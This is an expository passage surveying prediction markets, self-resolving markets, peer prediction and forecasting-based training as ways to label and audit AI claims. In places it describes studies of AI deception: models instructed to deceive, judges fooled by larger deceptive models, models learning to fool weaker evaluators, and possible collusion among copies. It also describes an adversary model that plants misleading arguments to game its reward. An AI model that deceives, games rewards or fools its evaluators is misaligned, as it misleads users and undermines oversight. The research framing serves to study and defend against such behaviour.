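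Earlier traders can be scored against the last trader's report instead of the truth because the last trader knows more than they do. Suppose an earlier trader believes a claim is 70% likely to be true. The last trader will see this trader's report and everything that later traders add. If those traders are all honest, the earlier trader should expect the last report to be 70% on average. If she expected it to be higher, she would already have a reason to raise her own estimate. She therefore does best by reporting 70%, even though the last trader never learns the answer.

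The flat fee is needed because a trader near the end could mislead the person who scores her. Srinivasan and colleagues give an example in which the first trader's information puts the probability at either 0.49 or 0.99, and the second trader knows almost nothing. Suppose the honest figure is 0.49. With *b* = 100 and an opening price of 0.50, the first trader earns practically nothing by reporting it. If she claims 0.99 instead, the second trader believes her and reports about the same, so she earns around $64.

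When many other people trade after her, their information outweighs the lie. The number needed depends mostly on how much each of them knows. The formula that Srinivasan and colleagues derive gives the number of later traders that guarantees a trader will expect the last report to be within one percentage point of her honest estimate, whatever she says herself:

| How often each trader's information is right | Later traders needed |
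|---|---|
| 90% | 11 |
| 70% | 45 |
| 60% | 149 |

Fewer than 45 traders may be enough in practice, since the formula covers the worst case. But paying 45 traders a flat fee of $5 each comes to $225, more than three times the $69 that an ordinary subsidised market can lose. The method is most expensive for obscure claims, where each trader knows little.

Traders earn money only by improving on the previous report, so they earn nothing by lazily repeating it. Manipulation is harder to prevent than lazy agreement. If one trader in ten works for the company whose product the claim is about, there is about a one in ten chance that the company supplies the final report, which is used as the answer. Srinivasan and colleagues suggest averaging several final reports, or having trusted people report last if the operator has enough of them.

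### A mistake that everyone shares

The proof that honesty pays assumes that traders start from the same beliefs, are fully rational, care only about their average earnings, and know all this about each other. It also assumes that each trader has some private information and that traders' errors are independent given the truth. Real people will break all of these assumptions to some extent, but for an AI developer the assumption of independent errors is the most worrying.

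Suppose ten traders start at 50%, each consults a source that is right 80% of the time, and all ten sources support the claim. If the sources are independent, the odds that the claim is true are 4 to the tenth power, or more than a million to one. If the ten sources are copies of one web page, the odds are only 4 to 1. Traders who wrongly treat them as independent will end up almost certain of claims that are false one time in five. Language models would be especially prone to this as traders, because developers train them on much of the same text. They might also share the mistake with the model whose claim they are judging.

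The payments then discourage the person who could correct the error. Suppose the price of a false claim has reached 0.98, and a chemist who knows better moves it to 0.10. In an ordinary market with *b* = 100, she makes about $381 when an experiment refutes the claim. In a self-resolving market, later traders who share the misconception move the price back to 0.98 and she loses about $216, so she won't trade if she expects this to happen.

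A developer could restore the chemist's incentive by having a reliable panel check some of the claims. At equal stakes, the panel would have to check about 36% of them for her to break even. If the checked claims paid ten times as much, checking about 5% would be enough.

### Settling a market on evidence

Hossain and colleagues (June 2026) want the result to depend on something outsiders can inspect. In their Evidence Markets, traders submit evidence as well as beliefs, and a market with no outside answer closes once it has collected a set number of evidence items. Their running example is a market on which AI model is better at a task. Each item is a test question with its answer, and it supports every model that answers correctly.

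A trader can earn money from evidence without placing a bet. If her evidence lowers *b* from 100 to 90 dollars while the probability is 0.50, she receives $6.93. At 0.95 she would expect only about $2, because a probability that high leaves little uncertainty about the answer.

Once the evidence is in, a weighted lottery picks the winner. Suppose model A answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and model B answers 60. Then

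chance that A wins = exp(0.8/τ) / (exp(0.8/τ) + exp(0.6/τ)),

where τ controls how random the draw is. A wins 88% of the time when τ is 0.1, but only 55% of the time when τ is 1. The randomness limits what traders can gain by hiding evidence that hurts their side. By Hossain and colleagues' formula, a trader who holds 10 of the 100 questions can change A's chance by at most 5 percentage points when τ is 1. When τ is 0.1, the formula guarantees only that she can't change it by more than 50 points, which is hardly a guarantee.

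So a price of 0.55 might mean that A is clearly better. A developer would learn more from the two scores, 80 and 60, than from the price. Hossain and colleagues allow for this by letting whoever opens the market use the collected evidence however they like.

They prove that the operator's loss has a fixed limit and that traders do best by reporting their true beliefs. When an outside event settles the market, traders also do best by submitting all their evidence. When the evidence itself settles the market, traders can still gain by withholding some of it, but the operator can make the possible gain as small as it likes by raising τ.

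These proofs cover traders who choose which genuine evidence to submit, but not traders who invent evidence. To catch invented evidence, a language model checks whether each item is relevant, correct and new. Anyone who disagrees with its decision can bid for the right to challenge it, staking money and submitting a written argument. The challenger gets the stake back with a small reward if the model reverses its decision, and loses the stake otherwise. Hossain and colleagues considered using peer prediction to check the evidence, but the checkers might also be traders, who would have a reason to approve only the evidence that helped their bets.

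The same model makes the first decision and rules on the challenge, so a mistake it learned in training could go uncorrected. Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that the model is a central point of failure, though they expect better models to make fewer errors. The rule for settling the market is also cruder than the rule for paying traders, because every accepted item counts equally. That is reasonable for test questions, but on a medical claim, ten small studies would outweigh one large trial.

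### Whether people bet on the question or on each other

Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams (2018), in *Self-resolving information markets*, argue that a much simpler design could work. Their market closes at a time the traders don't know and pays according to the closing price. Each trader has to guess what the others will bet on, and she can only be sure that they all have the question itself in mind. Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams therefore expect traders to bet on the answer they think is true. They compare this with the stock market, where nobody announces the correct value of a share, but traders still respond to a company's performance because they expect others to do so.

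Lehmann objects that such a market is a bubble, since the contract has no value apart from what people will pay for it. A share entitles its owner to part of a company's profits, so a patient investor can gain from buying an underpriced share even if other investors never change their minds. A contract in a self-resolving market provides no such income, so its buyer gains only if other traders come to value it more highly. Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams recognise this danger and quote the economist John Maynard Keynes on investors who try to anticipate "what average opinion expects the average opinion to be".

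Polymarket's disputes already work somewhat like this, because UMA voters lose money if they are in the minority. The Astral Codex Ten post *Mantic Monday* calls the vote a Keynesian beauty contest, but says the correct answer is the most natural one for voters to converge on. That is plausible when the answer is easy to look up, but for many of a chatbot's claims, a popular falsehood would be just as natural a choice. A trader who knows that the Great Wall of China isn't visible from the Moon might still bet that it is if she expects most other traders to believe it.

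The experiments so far are weak evidence for paying traders by the market's own prices, because the traders may have known little about the answers. Slamka, Jank and Skiera's *Second-Generation Prediction Markets for Information Aggregation* (2012) compared an ordinary market with three that paid this way. According to Lehmann, one used the closing price at a random time, another the closing price at a fixed time, and the third the average price weighted by trading volume. All three were almost as accurate as the ordinary market, and trading differed only in the last hours. But Lehmann notes that only 78 people took part, and that on yes/no questions the three markets did no better than chance. If the traders knew almost nothing about the answers, changing the payment rule couldn't have reduced accuracy much.

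Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams ran a test with six people, which they admit was too few for statistical conclusions. In *Self-resolving Information Markets*, Ahlstrom-Vij reports a larger experiment in which self-resolving and ordinary markets had practically the same average accuracy. Participants saw balls drawn from an urn and traded play money on the share that were black. Lehmann notes that strikingly few of them passed a comprehension check, so they may not have realised that the two markets paid differently. An urn is also an easy test, because people's draws are independent and nobody starts with a misconception about its contents.

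The psychology project Many Labs 2 took longer than planned, so the organisers of its replication market paid traders according to the market's final prices instead of the replication results. No trader objected. However, the traders had expected the replications to settle their bets, so the market's 75% accuracy isn't evidence that they would have done as well if they had known that final prices would determine their pay.

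Baillon, Peker and van der Zee ran a better test of effort, in which they fully explained the payments to participants. People guessed which of two boxes was the right one, and could do extra unpaid work to draw a marble from that box as a clue. Those whose pay depended on other people's choices did more of this work than people on a flat fee, but less than people who bet on the actual answer. Paying people based on their peers' answers can evidently motivate some research, though Lehmann mentions that a very similar method had no effect in another study.

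Reciprocal scoring has some of the most promising results. It pays people more when their group's forecast is close to that of a separate group, and neither group sees the other's answers. The Astral Codex Ten post *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains that if each group expects the others to aim for accuracy, the most accurate answer is the natural one for them to converge on.

Ezra Karger and colleagues tested a version of this with 1,284 online participants and ten forecasting tasks. Some participants received a flat fee, some earned more for being close to the real outcome, and others for being close to the forecasts of a team of superforecasters. Lehmann reports that those paid to match the superforecasters were significantly more accurate than those on the flat fee. They spent as much time and consulted as many sources as those paid by the outcome, and were slightly less accurate, though the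 difference in accuracy wasn't significant.

The participants knew they had to match unusually good forecasters, and those forecasters were paid according to real outcomes. The experiment shows that people will work to predict a panel they respect, which is encouraging for a developer who wants to predict a panel's verdicts. It doesn't show that two ordinary groups would stay honest if each were paid only for matching the other.

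In a second study, Karger and colleagues had two teams of experienced forecasters predict each other's estimates of how government policies affected COVID-19 deaths. The teams gave fairly similar answers, but nobody can observe how many people would have died under other policies. They may have agreed because they were both right, or because they had read the same research.

Lehmann concludes that the evidence for all these methods is still too sparse and weak to recommend using them in science, policy or business. He mainly blames their complexity, since a payment rule can't motivate people who don't understand it. Researchers could test the simpler methods on questions whose answers they already know, including some that most participants get wrong.

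## Experiments that train models on outcomes, prices and peer reports

A language model doesn't need to understand a reward rule to be trained on it, because the algorithm moves the model toward whatever gets more reward. Lehmann's complaint that people don't understand complicated payment rules therefore doesn't apply. Unfortunately, the training works just as well when the rule is flawed. Researchers have now tried several rules, mostly to make models better at forecasting, and a few have checked whether the training also changes what models say about settled facts.

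### What each target teaches

Under the negative Brier score, a model does best by reporting *p*, the chance that a claim is true given everything the model knows. If the developer puts the market price *m* in place of the outcome, a model that reports *q* has an expected reward of

−(*q* − average of *m*)² − variance of *m*,

where the average and variance run over all the claims that look alike to the model. The best report is now the average price. Random errors in prices cancel out, but the model learns any error that the prices share. If traders put such claims at 65% on average and only 60% come true, the model learns to say 65%, however many prices the developer collects.

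Outcomes are right on average, but each one is very noisy. With *N* similar and independent events, the expected squared error of an estimate is

from outcomes: *p*(1 − *p*)/*N*

from prices: bias² + variance/*N*.

In this invented example, the true chance is 60%, and prices are 5 points too high on average, with a standard deviation of 10 points. The table shows the typical error (the square root of the expected squared error) in percentage points.

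| Similar events | Outcomes only | Prices only | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49.0 | 11.2 | 25.1 |
| 10 | 15.5 | 5.9 | 8.3 |
| 92 | 5.1 | 5.1 | 3.6 |
| 1,000 | 1.5 | 5.0 | 2.6 |

Prices are the better label up to about 92 events. That threshold depends almost entirely on the bias. It would be 575 with a bias of 2 points and 23 with a bias of 10 points, whereas removing the random scatter would only raise it from 92 to 96. In practice nobody can count *N*, because a model also learns about one election from other elections, and it isn't clear how similar two events have to be to count toward it.

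Near the crossover, averaging the two labels beats using either alone, assuming their random errors are unrelated. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* recommends using both for roughly this reason, and suggests several ways to do it. A developer could reward the model for matching the outcome but penalise it for reports far from the price, with a smaller penalty where few people traded. Or the developer could include the price in the question and reward the model only for matching the outcome. With the first method, if the reward gives equal weight to the squared distances from price and outcome, the best report in the example is 62.5%, which halves the bias.

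A later price can also be a good label for an earlier question. *Advancing Event Forecasting* uses the example of someone asking in December 2023 whether SpaceX will complete an orbital flight by the following June. Suppose a test in February has an even chance of success, and the flight has an 80% chance if the test succeeds and a 40% chance if it fails. The right answer in December is 0.60. An accurate price after the test will be either 0.80 or 0.40, so its average squared difference from 0.60 is 0.04, compared with 0.24 for the final outcome. Traders will also know the test result by then, so the later price won't include any mistake they would have made in predicting it. In the paper's simulations, the later price was sometimes the best of the three labels. Training on later prices would let a developer use claims that won't resolve for years, although prices on such claims may still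 be too close to 50%.

Where no market exists, the paper suggests asking a model at the later date. This would extend training to loosely worded questions, such as whether ChatGPT had a positive effect on English teaching. But the reward would then be the verdict of a language model evaluator.

The paper also warns that someone could create biased markets because they expect developers to train on the prices.

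### Learning from resolved market questions

An early method, by Danny Halawi and colleagues (2024), used both prices and outcomes. According to *Advancing Event Forecasting*, they counted a model's answer as correct if it was within 15 percentage points of the market's forecast, in the direction of the eventual outcome. For example, if the market's forecast was 60% and the event happened, they accepted answers between 60% and 75%. They excluded markets with few participants. They then trained the model to imitate the reasoning behind its accepted answers.

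This filter excludes wild guesses that happened to be right, but it limits what the model can learn about the market's mistakes. Suppose the market's estimate is 60%, the true chance is 80%, and accepted answers spread evenly over the allowed range. The accepted answers average 67.5% when the event happens, which is four times in five, and 52.5% when it doesn't, so the model learns to estimate about 64.5%. If the true chance is instead 50%, the accepted answers average 60%, so the model doesn't correct the market's error at all.

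In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) rewarded a model for how well its forecasts matched outcomes, using the negative Brier score and leaving out the market price. They started from a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model and 10,000 resolved yes/no questions from Polymarket. For each question, they picked a random date while the market was open and gave the model news headlines from before that date. In another experiment, they added 100,000 questions that a language model had generated from sources such as news articles. Each model trained on the questions in chronological order and only once, because on a second pass it would already have learned the answers.

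They tested the result on 1,265 later Polymarket questions. The calibration error in the table is the average gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies.

| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| The model before training | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| After training, combining seven runs | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Polymarket's price at the same moment | 0.151 | 0.043 |

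The trained model was more accurate than o1, then a leading model and probably far larger. It closed about two fifths of the gap between the original model and the market. Not all of that improvement came from the market questions, since a single model trained on only the original 10,000 questions scored 0.199.

The training also made the model overconfident. A popular algorithm called GRPO asks a model the same question several times, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides the difference by the spread of rewards in the group. Dividing by the spread breaks the scoring rule. Suppose a claim has a 90% chance of being true and the model gives two answers, 0.90 and 1.00. If the claim is true, 1.00 earns 0.01 more than 0.90. If it is false, 1.00 earns 0.19 less. The honest answer, 0.90, therefore earns more on average. But division by the spread makes both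 gaps the same size, and since 1.00 earns more nine times out of ten, the model learns to be certain.

Turtel and colleagues saw this happen. With standard GRPO and no other safeguards, 39.3% of the model's forecasts were within ten percentage points of 0 or 100%, and many were exactly 0 or 100%. Without the division, only 7.9% were that extreme, but the model sometimes switched into Chinese or produced gibberish. They added penalties for both, which reduced but did not eliminate the problem. A developer who adopts a proper scoring rule therefore still has to check that the training algorithm preserves it.

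Although the trained model was less accurate than the market, its forecasts contained some information that prices lacked. Turtel and colleagues simulated buying one share on every test question, choosing the side that was underpriced according to the model and paying a cent more than the last price. The bets cost $433 and made a profit of $52. Almost all the profit came from markets priced between 40 and 60 cents, where the model's bets won 11.8 percentage points more often than the prices implied. Where the market was confident, betting against it did no better than chance. A simulation with single shares gives little evidence of how much anyone could earn, but a reward for matching market prices would have penalised the model for these profitable disagreements.

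Turtel's firm, Lightning Rod, has continued this work. Its *AI reaches human superforecaster range* (2026) describes Foresight-V4, a small forecasting model that runs on a single GPU and can be trained for particular subjects. The claim in the title is the company's own assessment. In July 2026, the company had only just submitted the model to upcoming rounds of an independent test.

### Making questions from the news

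Markets supply a limited number of training questions, and most are yes/no, so a model can get them right half the time with bad reasoning. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) made their own questions from 248,321 news articles. One language model wrote up to three questions per article, such as who would be confirmed as Ukraine's prime minister by 17 July 2025. Another checked that the article settled the answer, picked the best question and removed hints about the answer. This left 52,183 questions with short answers, usually a name or a place.

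The training set cost about $2,200, or four cents per question, compared with the $69 that a small subsidised market could lose on a single claim. It was cheap because journalists had already found out what happened. The method can't label a claim if no news report establishes whether it is true.

The questions also need careful cleaning. Over 40% of the selected questions contained their own answer, despite instructions to avoid this. Training on uncleaned questions made the model worse at forecasting. Training on 10,000 fully filtered questions gave better results than training on 30,000 cleaned only of leaked answers.

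Chandak and colleagues asked the model for its best answer and the probability *q* that the answer was right. They rewarded it with a version of the Brier score, which gives 1 − (1 − *q*)² for a right answer and −*q*² for a wrong one. If the answer has a probability *p* of being right, honestly reporting *q* = *p* gives an average reward of *p*². On a hard question where the best guess has a 5% chance of being right, that is 0.0025, barely more than the zero the model could get by answering "Unknown" with *q* = 0. With this reward, the model answered "Unknown" about 40% of the time.

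They fixed this by adding one point for a right answer. The expected reward for the same guess rose to 0.0525, and "Unknown" answers fell to about 4%. The extra point doesn't depend on the probability the model states, so the model still earns the highest expected reward by stating its probability honestly. Rewarding only right answers, without the Brier term, led to poor calibration.

The combined reward is sensible for forecasting, where an unlikely guess can be useful. For a chatbot, it brings back part of the problem Kalai and colleagues describe, because the model again gains by guessing. A guess labelled "5% likely" isn't misleading, but a product that shows the guess without the number would present something made up as an answer.

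After training, Chandak and colleagues' eight-billion-parameter model had a better Brier score on 302 questions from May to August 2025 than GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model fifteen times its size. The test used different news outlets from the training data, so the model couldn't do well just by learning one outlet's habits.

To compare their own news questions with market questions, they also trained copies of a model on 20,000 news questions, 20,000 resolved Manifold questions, or 10,000 of each. They tested the copies on new open-ended questions, using their version of the Brier score, in which higher is better. The model scored −0.009 before training, 0.086 after training on news questions, 0.065 after training on the mixture, and only 0.004 after training on Manifold questions. On yes/no questions from Metaculus, however, training on Manifold questions or the mixture helped, while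 training on news questions alone brought no improvement. Since training on one format of forecasting question carried over so poorly to another, a developer shouldn't assume that such training carries over to ordinary conversation.

The "outcome" in this experiment also depended on language models. One determined what each article established, and another determined whether the trained model's answer matched it. In manual checks, the matching was right at least 95% of the time. This is enough to train a useful forecaster, but the remaining errors could matter if concentrated in one kind of question.

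None of these studies trained one copy of a model on prices and another on the outcomes of the same questions. The claim that prices are better for rare events and outcomes are better for common ones is therefore based on calculations and simulations.

### Whether the market still has something to teach

A price reward holds back a model that is already more accurate than the market, so it matters how good AI forecasters have become.

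Forecasting bots have improved quickly against human experts. Metaculus runs tournaments in which bots and its professional forecasters answer the same questions, and it hides the professionals' forecasts so that the bots can't copy them. It compares the combined forecast of ten professionals with that of the ten bots that did best on other questions. A negative score means the bots did worse.

| Tournament | Bots' score against the professionals |
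|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

Wilson (2026) reported the summer results in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, published on December 1. The 0.26-point gap is far too small to distinguish from zero. Four of the ten professionals still individually beat every bot, down from nine in the spring. Combining more bots didn't help, since the combined forecast of all 274 scored −12.08.

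De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that AI agents held five of the top ten places in another Metaculus contest in August. A year earlier he had written that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions.

ForecastBench, a continuing test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, supports the same conclusion. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system, which combines several models with searches for recent news, also ranked above the superforecasters on questions taken from prediction platforms. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters made their predictions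 in a single round in 2024, while the AI systems keep improving. The objection is fair, and the institute planned a new round of human forecasts for the autumn.

A system can match experts without beating the market. On those platform questions, ForecastBench shows every forecaster the market price, so a system can score well by repeating it. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compared 527 entries with the market price on the day forecasts were due. Of these, 442 did significantly worse than the market, and none did demonstrably better after a correction for multiple tests. The comparison put the entries at a slight disadvantage, because the price in their prompts was ten days older. On questions where both prices are known, the older price was slightly less accurate, with a Brier score of 0.084 compared with 0.077 for the newer one.

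Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest to clearly beating the market, with Brier scores better than the market's by 0.022 and 0.017 respectively. Dominus argues that both should be tested without the correction, because other people had singled them out before he ran the analysis. Without it, both beat the market. His argument is stronger for the superforecasters, because the institute had singled out Cassi's system for ranking high on much of the same data.

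Ordinary language models are much weaker forecasters without help. ForecastBench tests its own baseline models with and without the market price, scoring them on an index where always answering 50% earns 50 and perfection earns 100. The models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, though copying the price unchanged would have scored 70.9. Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, gave older Claude models Polymarket questions with no news, search or prices, and found that their Brier scores beat the base rate by only 0.024 to 0.033. A chatbot answering from memory is in roughly that position, so it could still learn a good deal from an accurate price.

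For the best systems, though, prices near 50% are probably the worst labels. Dominus found that forecasters did best relative to the market on questions with such prices, and Turtel and colleagues' model made its simulated profits on them too. A developer could use prices to train a weak model and then switch to outcomes as the model improves. It could also keep showing a strong model the price but reward it only for outcomes, so that the model can learn when to depart from it. The baseline models failed even to copy a good price, which suggests that this skill needs training.

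Markets and experts can also share a bias about a whole subject and pass it on to models trained on their forecasts. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that human and AI superforecasters have underestimated the speed of AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics that year, and it solved one in September. One surprise at 5% proves little, but training on forecasts can't average away an error that repeatedly goes in the same direction.

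### From forecasts to other statements

Training a model to forecast better doesn't necessarily make it a more truthful chatbot. Turtel and colleagues measured only forecasts of events. Chandak and colleagues also gave their trained model three tests of existing knowledge, without search results. SimpleQA asks short factual questions, while GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro are difficult exams covering science and many other subjects. The model's calibration improved on all three, even though it was trained on future events.

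This is the best evidence so far that an outcome reward can make a model more honest about its uncertainty outside forecasting. The evidence that it reduces falsehoods is weaker. An earlier abstract of *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* reported that training "reduces hallucinations, as measured using SimpleQA". The full paper says only that developers can use the better calibration to reduce hallucinations, for example by substituting "I do not know" for any answer with a stated probability below 10%. Without that extra rule, a well-calibrated model can still give the wrong year with a stated confidence of 8%.

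Training made the model's beliefs more consistent overall, but less consistent in one respect. Chandak and colleagues asked it about related claims about events up to 2028. Across ten kinds of logical check, its contradictions fell by 15% on one measure and 4% on another. But when they asked about a claim and its negation, whose probabilities should add up to 100%, contradictions rose by 46% and 37%. An auditor might therefore get a different answer from the same model by asking about the negation instead of the claim.

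All these tests used short answers that a program could grade. Chandak and colleagues left out long answers because it is unclear how to grade them, but most of what a chatbot says is in long answers. A reply with twelve factual claims, three recommendations and one probability at the end gives the training algorithm very little information.

Causal claims also lack an outcome to train on, because no event settles them directly. Alexander reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions about a year earlier and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary forecasts. The institute is now using Freeciv, a computer strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what would have happened. This would provide outcomes for training on causal claims, but only for claims about the game.

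Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, did train a model on statements about existing knowledge, using a form of peer prediction. Several models answer the same question. A separate model, called the expert, estimates how likely one model's answer is, first without and then with another model's answer in front of it. The model whose answer served as the clue receives

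ln(probability with the clue / probability without it).

A clue that raises the probability from 20% to 40% scores ln 2, or 0.69, and one that lowers it from 20% to 10% scores −0.69. The expert only has to detect that one answer makes another more likely, without having the right answer itself, which may be why a very small model is enough.

Qiu and colleagues first made an eight-billion-parameter model much less accurate by training it on 50,000 deceptive answers. They then collected answers from four copies of the model, one of which they had instructed to deceive, and trained the damaged model on 120,000 pairs of answers to prefer the high-scoring answer to the low-scoring one. The questions came from a pool of about 37,000 on mathematics, science, law, medicine and other subjects, and the researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results. An expert model with 0.135 billion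 parameters was enough to restore most of the lost accuracy. Training on a language model's direct judgments worked less well, even when that model had seven billion parameters.

Separate tests measured how well the scores identified models that had been instructed to deceive. A language model acting as judge did worse than random guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times its size. The peer-prediction scores still worked when the models were over 100 times larger than the expert. This is promising for developers who worry that their models will learn to fool weaker evaluators, as Wen and colleagues' models learned to fool hurried people. The method takes somewhat more computing time than a judge. Evaluating two models on the full set of questions took 20 to 80 hours of GPU time, whereas a judge took 10 to 30 hours for one model.

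Qiu and colleagues report that the same training had little effect on models they hadn't damaged first, so the experiment doesn't show that peer prediction would make a normal model more truthful. An undamaged model's remaining errors may be mostly ones that its copies share, and peer prediction rewards those errors just as it rewards the truth.

Honest copies also outnumbered deceptive ones in this set-up, because three of the four had no instructions to deceive. Qiu and colleagues prove their results for the case where one model deceives and the rest stay honest, and they name collusion as an unsolved problem. Copies of one commercial model could plausibly all drift in the same direction during training, even without colluding. A harder test would make most of the copies deceive in the same way, or teach all four the same falsehood, and then check whether truthful answers still score higher.

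## Auditing a model's claims, and markets in which models trade

An audit can work from a sample of a model's outputs, while training requires a score for every one. Audits are therefore well suited to markets in which traders bet on what a trusted panel would conclude. AI models could do the trading, which would make the audit much cheaper but easier to corrupt.

### Betting on verdicts that mostly never come

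The auditor splits the model's answers into separate claims and publishes who sits on the panel, how long the panel spends on each claim and what evidence it may use. A market then opens for each claim, where traders bet on whether the panel would uphold it. After trading closes, the auditor draws a few claims at random and sends them to the panel, which doesn't see the prices. The markets on those claims pay out according to the verdicts, and everyone who bet on the other claims gets their money back. The closing prices serve as labels for the claims the panel never judged.

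The draw has to come after trading, because traders who knew which claims the panel would judge would ignore the rest. Every claim also needs some chance of being drawn. If the panel saw only claims priced near 0.50, it would never judge a false claim that someone had pushed to 0.95. The auditor can still draw doubtful claims more often, as long as it pays proportionally more on the claims it is less likely to draw.

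*Crowdsourcing moderation without sacrificing quality* (Christiano, 2016) proposed an early version for online discussions. A trusted moderator judges a small number of comments, and a machine-learning model uses other users' judgments to predict how the moderator would judge the rest. Someone could game this predictor by setting up fake accounts that vote in a fixed pattern on comments the moderator is sure to hide, then using the same pattern on a comment they dislike. Making voters bet on the verdict would discourage this, because the attacker would lose money whenever the moderator reviewed that comment.

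### What the design saves

Suppose an auditor has 10,000 claims, the panel will judge 2% of them, and forming a good opinion on one claim costs a trader $20 in research. In a subsidised market that opens at 0.50, a trader who correctly moves the price to 0.80 expects to earn about 0.193*b* if the market pays out, where *b* is the liquidity parameter. Because only 2% of the markets pay out, her expected earnings are about 0.00385*b*. To cover her $20, *b* must be near 5,200, compared with the 100 used in earlier examples.

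The auditor then expects to lose about $1,000 on each of the 200 markets that pay out, or $200,000 in total, which is the cost of researching 10,000 claims at $20 each. Drawing fewer claims saves on panel verdicts but not on research, because halving the number of draws doubles the *b* that traders need.

| Cost of one panel verdict | Panel judges all 10,000 | Panel judges 200, traders need $20 a claim | Panel judges 200, traders need $0.20 a claim |
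|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | $50,000 | $201,000 | $3,000 |
| $20 | $200,000 | $204,000 | $6,000 |
| $100 | $1,000,000 | $220,000 | $22,000 |
| $1,000 | $10,000,000 | $400,000 | $202,000 |

With human traders, the market is worth having only if a verdict costs more than about $20.41. The threshold is very different in the last column, which is based on a guess at what AI traders might cost.

The figures for human traders are optimistic, because $20 per claim only just covers the research. A trader who studies 100 claims spends $2,000, and there is a 13% chance that the auditor draws none of them. She must also put up about $4,750 on each claim to move its price to 0.80. The gamble Hanson proposed for news stories would reduce that stake to about $95, but she would lose it 98% of the time.

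### A trial on economic history

Ozzie Gooen calls the general approach prediction-augmented evaluation. *[Part 2] Amplifying generalist research via forecasting* describes a trial he ran with Jacob Lagerros and others. Elizabeth Van Nostrand, a researcher known for spot-checking the claims in books, picked ten claims from a history of European industrialisation. One was that Britain's laws had favoured industry more than those of continental Europe. Nineteen forecasters predicted what she would conclude about each claim if she researched it for roughly 45 minutes. She then spent six hours researching eight of the ten, drawn at random.

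The forecasters came from a network of people interested in forecasting. Their average prediction scored about as well as giving a 70% chance to an event that then happens. Van Nostrand's first guesses, made in three minutes each, scored about as badly as giving such an event a 5% chance. A second group, recruited from an online platform for small paid tasks, did little better than her guesses.

A forecast from the nineteen cost 20% more than asking Van Nostrand directly, even without counting the organisers' time. Each dollar spent on forecasters bought about 73% as much information as a dollar spent on her, which implies the forecasts supplied nearly 90% of the information her research would have. Most of the improvement came from the first two forecasts on each question, so a much smaller group might have been good value, but the first person to forecast on most questions was also one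 of the best.

The trial gives some hope that people can predict a careful judge's verdicts. But Van Nostrand judged 80% of the claims, so it doesn't show how hard forecasters would work if she were going to judge only 2%. She also read the forecasters' sources, with their opinions removed, before deciding, which may have brought her verdicts closer to their predictions.

*[Part 1] Amplifying generalist research via forecasting* suggests asking forecasters for their own beliefs as well as their predictions of the judge. Someone who predicts the judge well but disagrees with her may know something she doesn't. An auditor could send the claims with the most such disagreement to a second panel. Gooen also asks, in *Prediction evaluations may be best when minimally novel*, how to divide a budget between predictors and evaluators, and suspects that an organiser can spend less on the evaluators.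 That would be risky in an audit of an AI model, because traders will repeat, across thousands of claims, any mistake they expect the panel to make.

### One model predicts, another argues

Hubinger (2020), in *AI safety via market making*, proposes a market with no money and only two participants. One model, the market maker, predicts what a person will eventually think of a claim. The other, the adversary, writes an argument meant to move the person's opinion as far as possible from that prediction. The market maker revises its prediction after each argument, and the adversary writes another until the prediction stops changing. The person then reads all the arguments and states a probability.

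Training rewards the market maker for keeping its prediction close to the person's final answer at every step, and rewards the adversary for how far each argument moves that prediction. After training, the developer discards the adversary and questions the market maker.

Suppose the claim is that a supplement prevents colds, and the market maker opens at 0.60. The adversary cites a large trial that found no benefit, and the prediction falls to 0.15. The adversary then cites a small trial in athletes that found a benefit, which raises the prediction to 0.25, and nothing else it can write changes the prediction. If the person also ends up at 0.25, the market maker learns to open nearer 0.25 on similar claims, before seeing any arguments.

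If some argument would still change the prediction, the adversary has a reason to find it. A stable prediction should therefore match what the person would think after hearing every argument that could sway them. Hubinger compares this with AI safety via debate, in which two models argue for different answers before a judge. The judge hears the best case for only two answers, whereas Hubinger's market allows any persuasive argument.

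The adversary must optimize only for the reward from its current argument. If it planned ahead, it could use a misleading argument to raise the prediction from 0.60 to 0.90, then refute that argument to lower the prediction to 0.20. This would earn it 1.00 (0.30 + 0.70), compared with 0.40 for going straight to 0.20. Hubinger wants an overseer to check both models for such planning, which he thinks is easier to detect within a single exchange than across many.

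The more basic difficulty is that the market maker learns what persuades people, and Hubinger concedes that a person might find false arguments more convincing than true ones. If a vivid anecdote persuades someone more than a correct statistical rebuttal, the stable prediction is wrong, and better training only makes the market maker better at predicting that person's mistake. Hubinger hopes to reduce the problem by letting the adversary question an earlier copy of itself and inspect that copy's internal workings. The adversary could then earn a reward by exposing its own lies, provided the inspection tools are good enough to find them.

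The predictions might also never settle. If every answer has some persuasive argument against it, the adversary can always move the person again.

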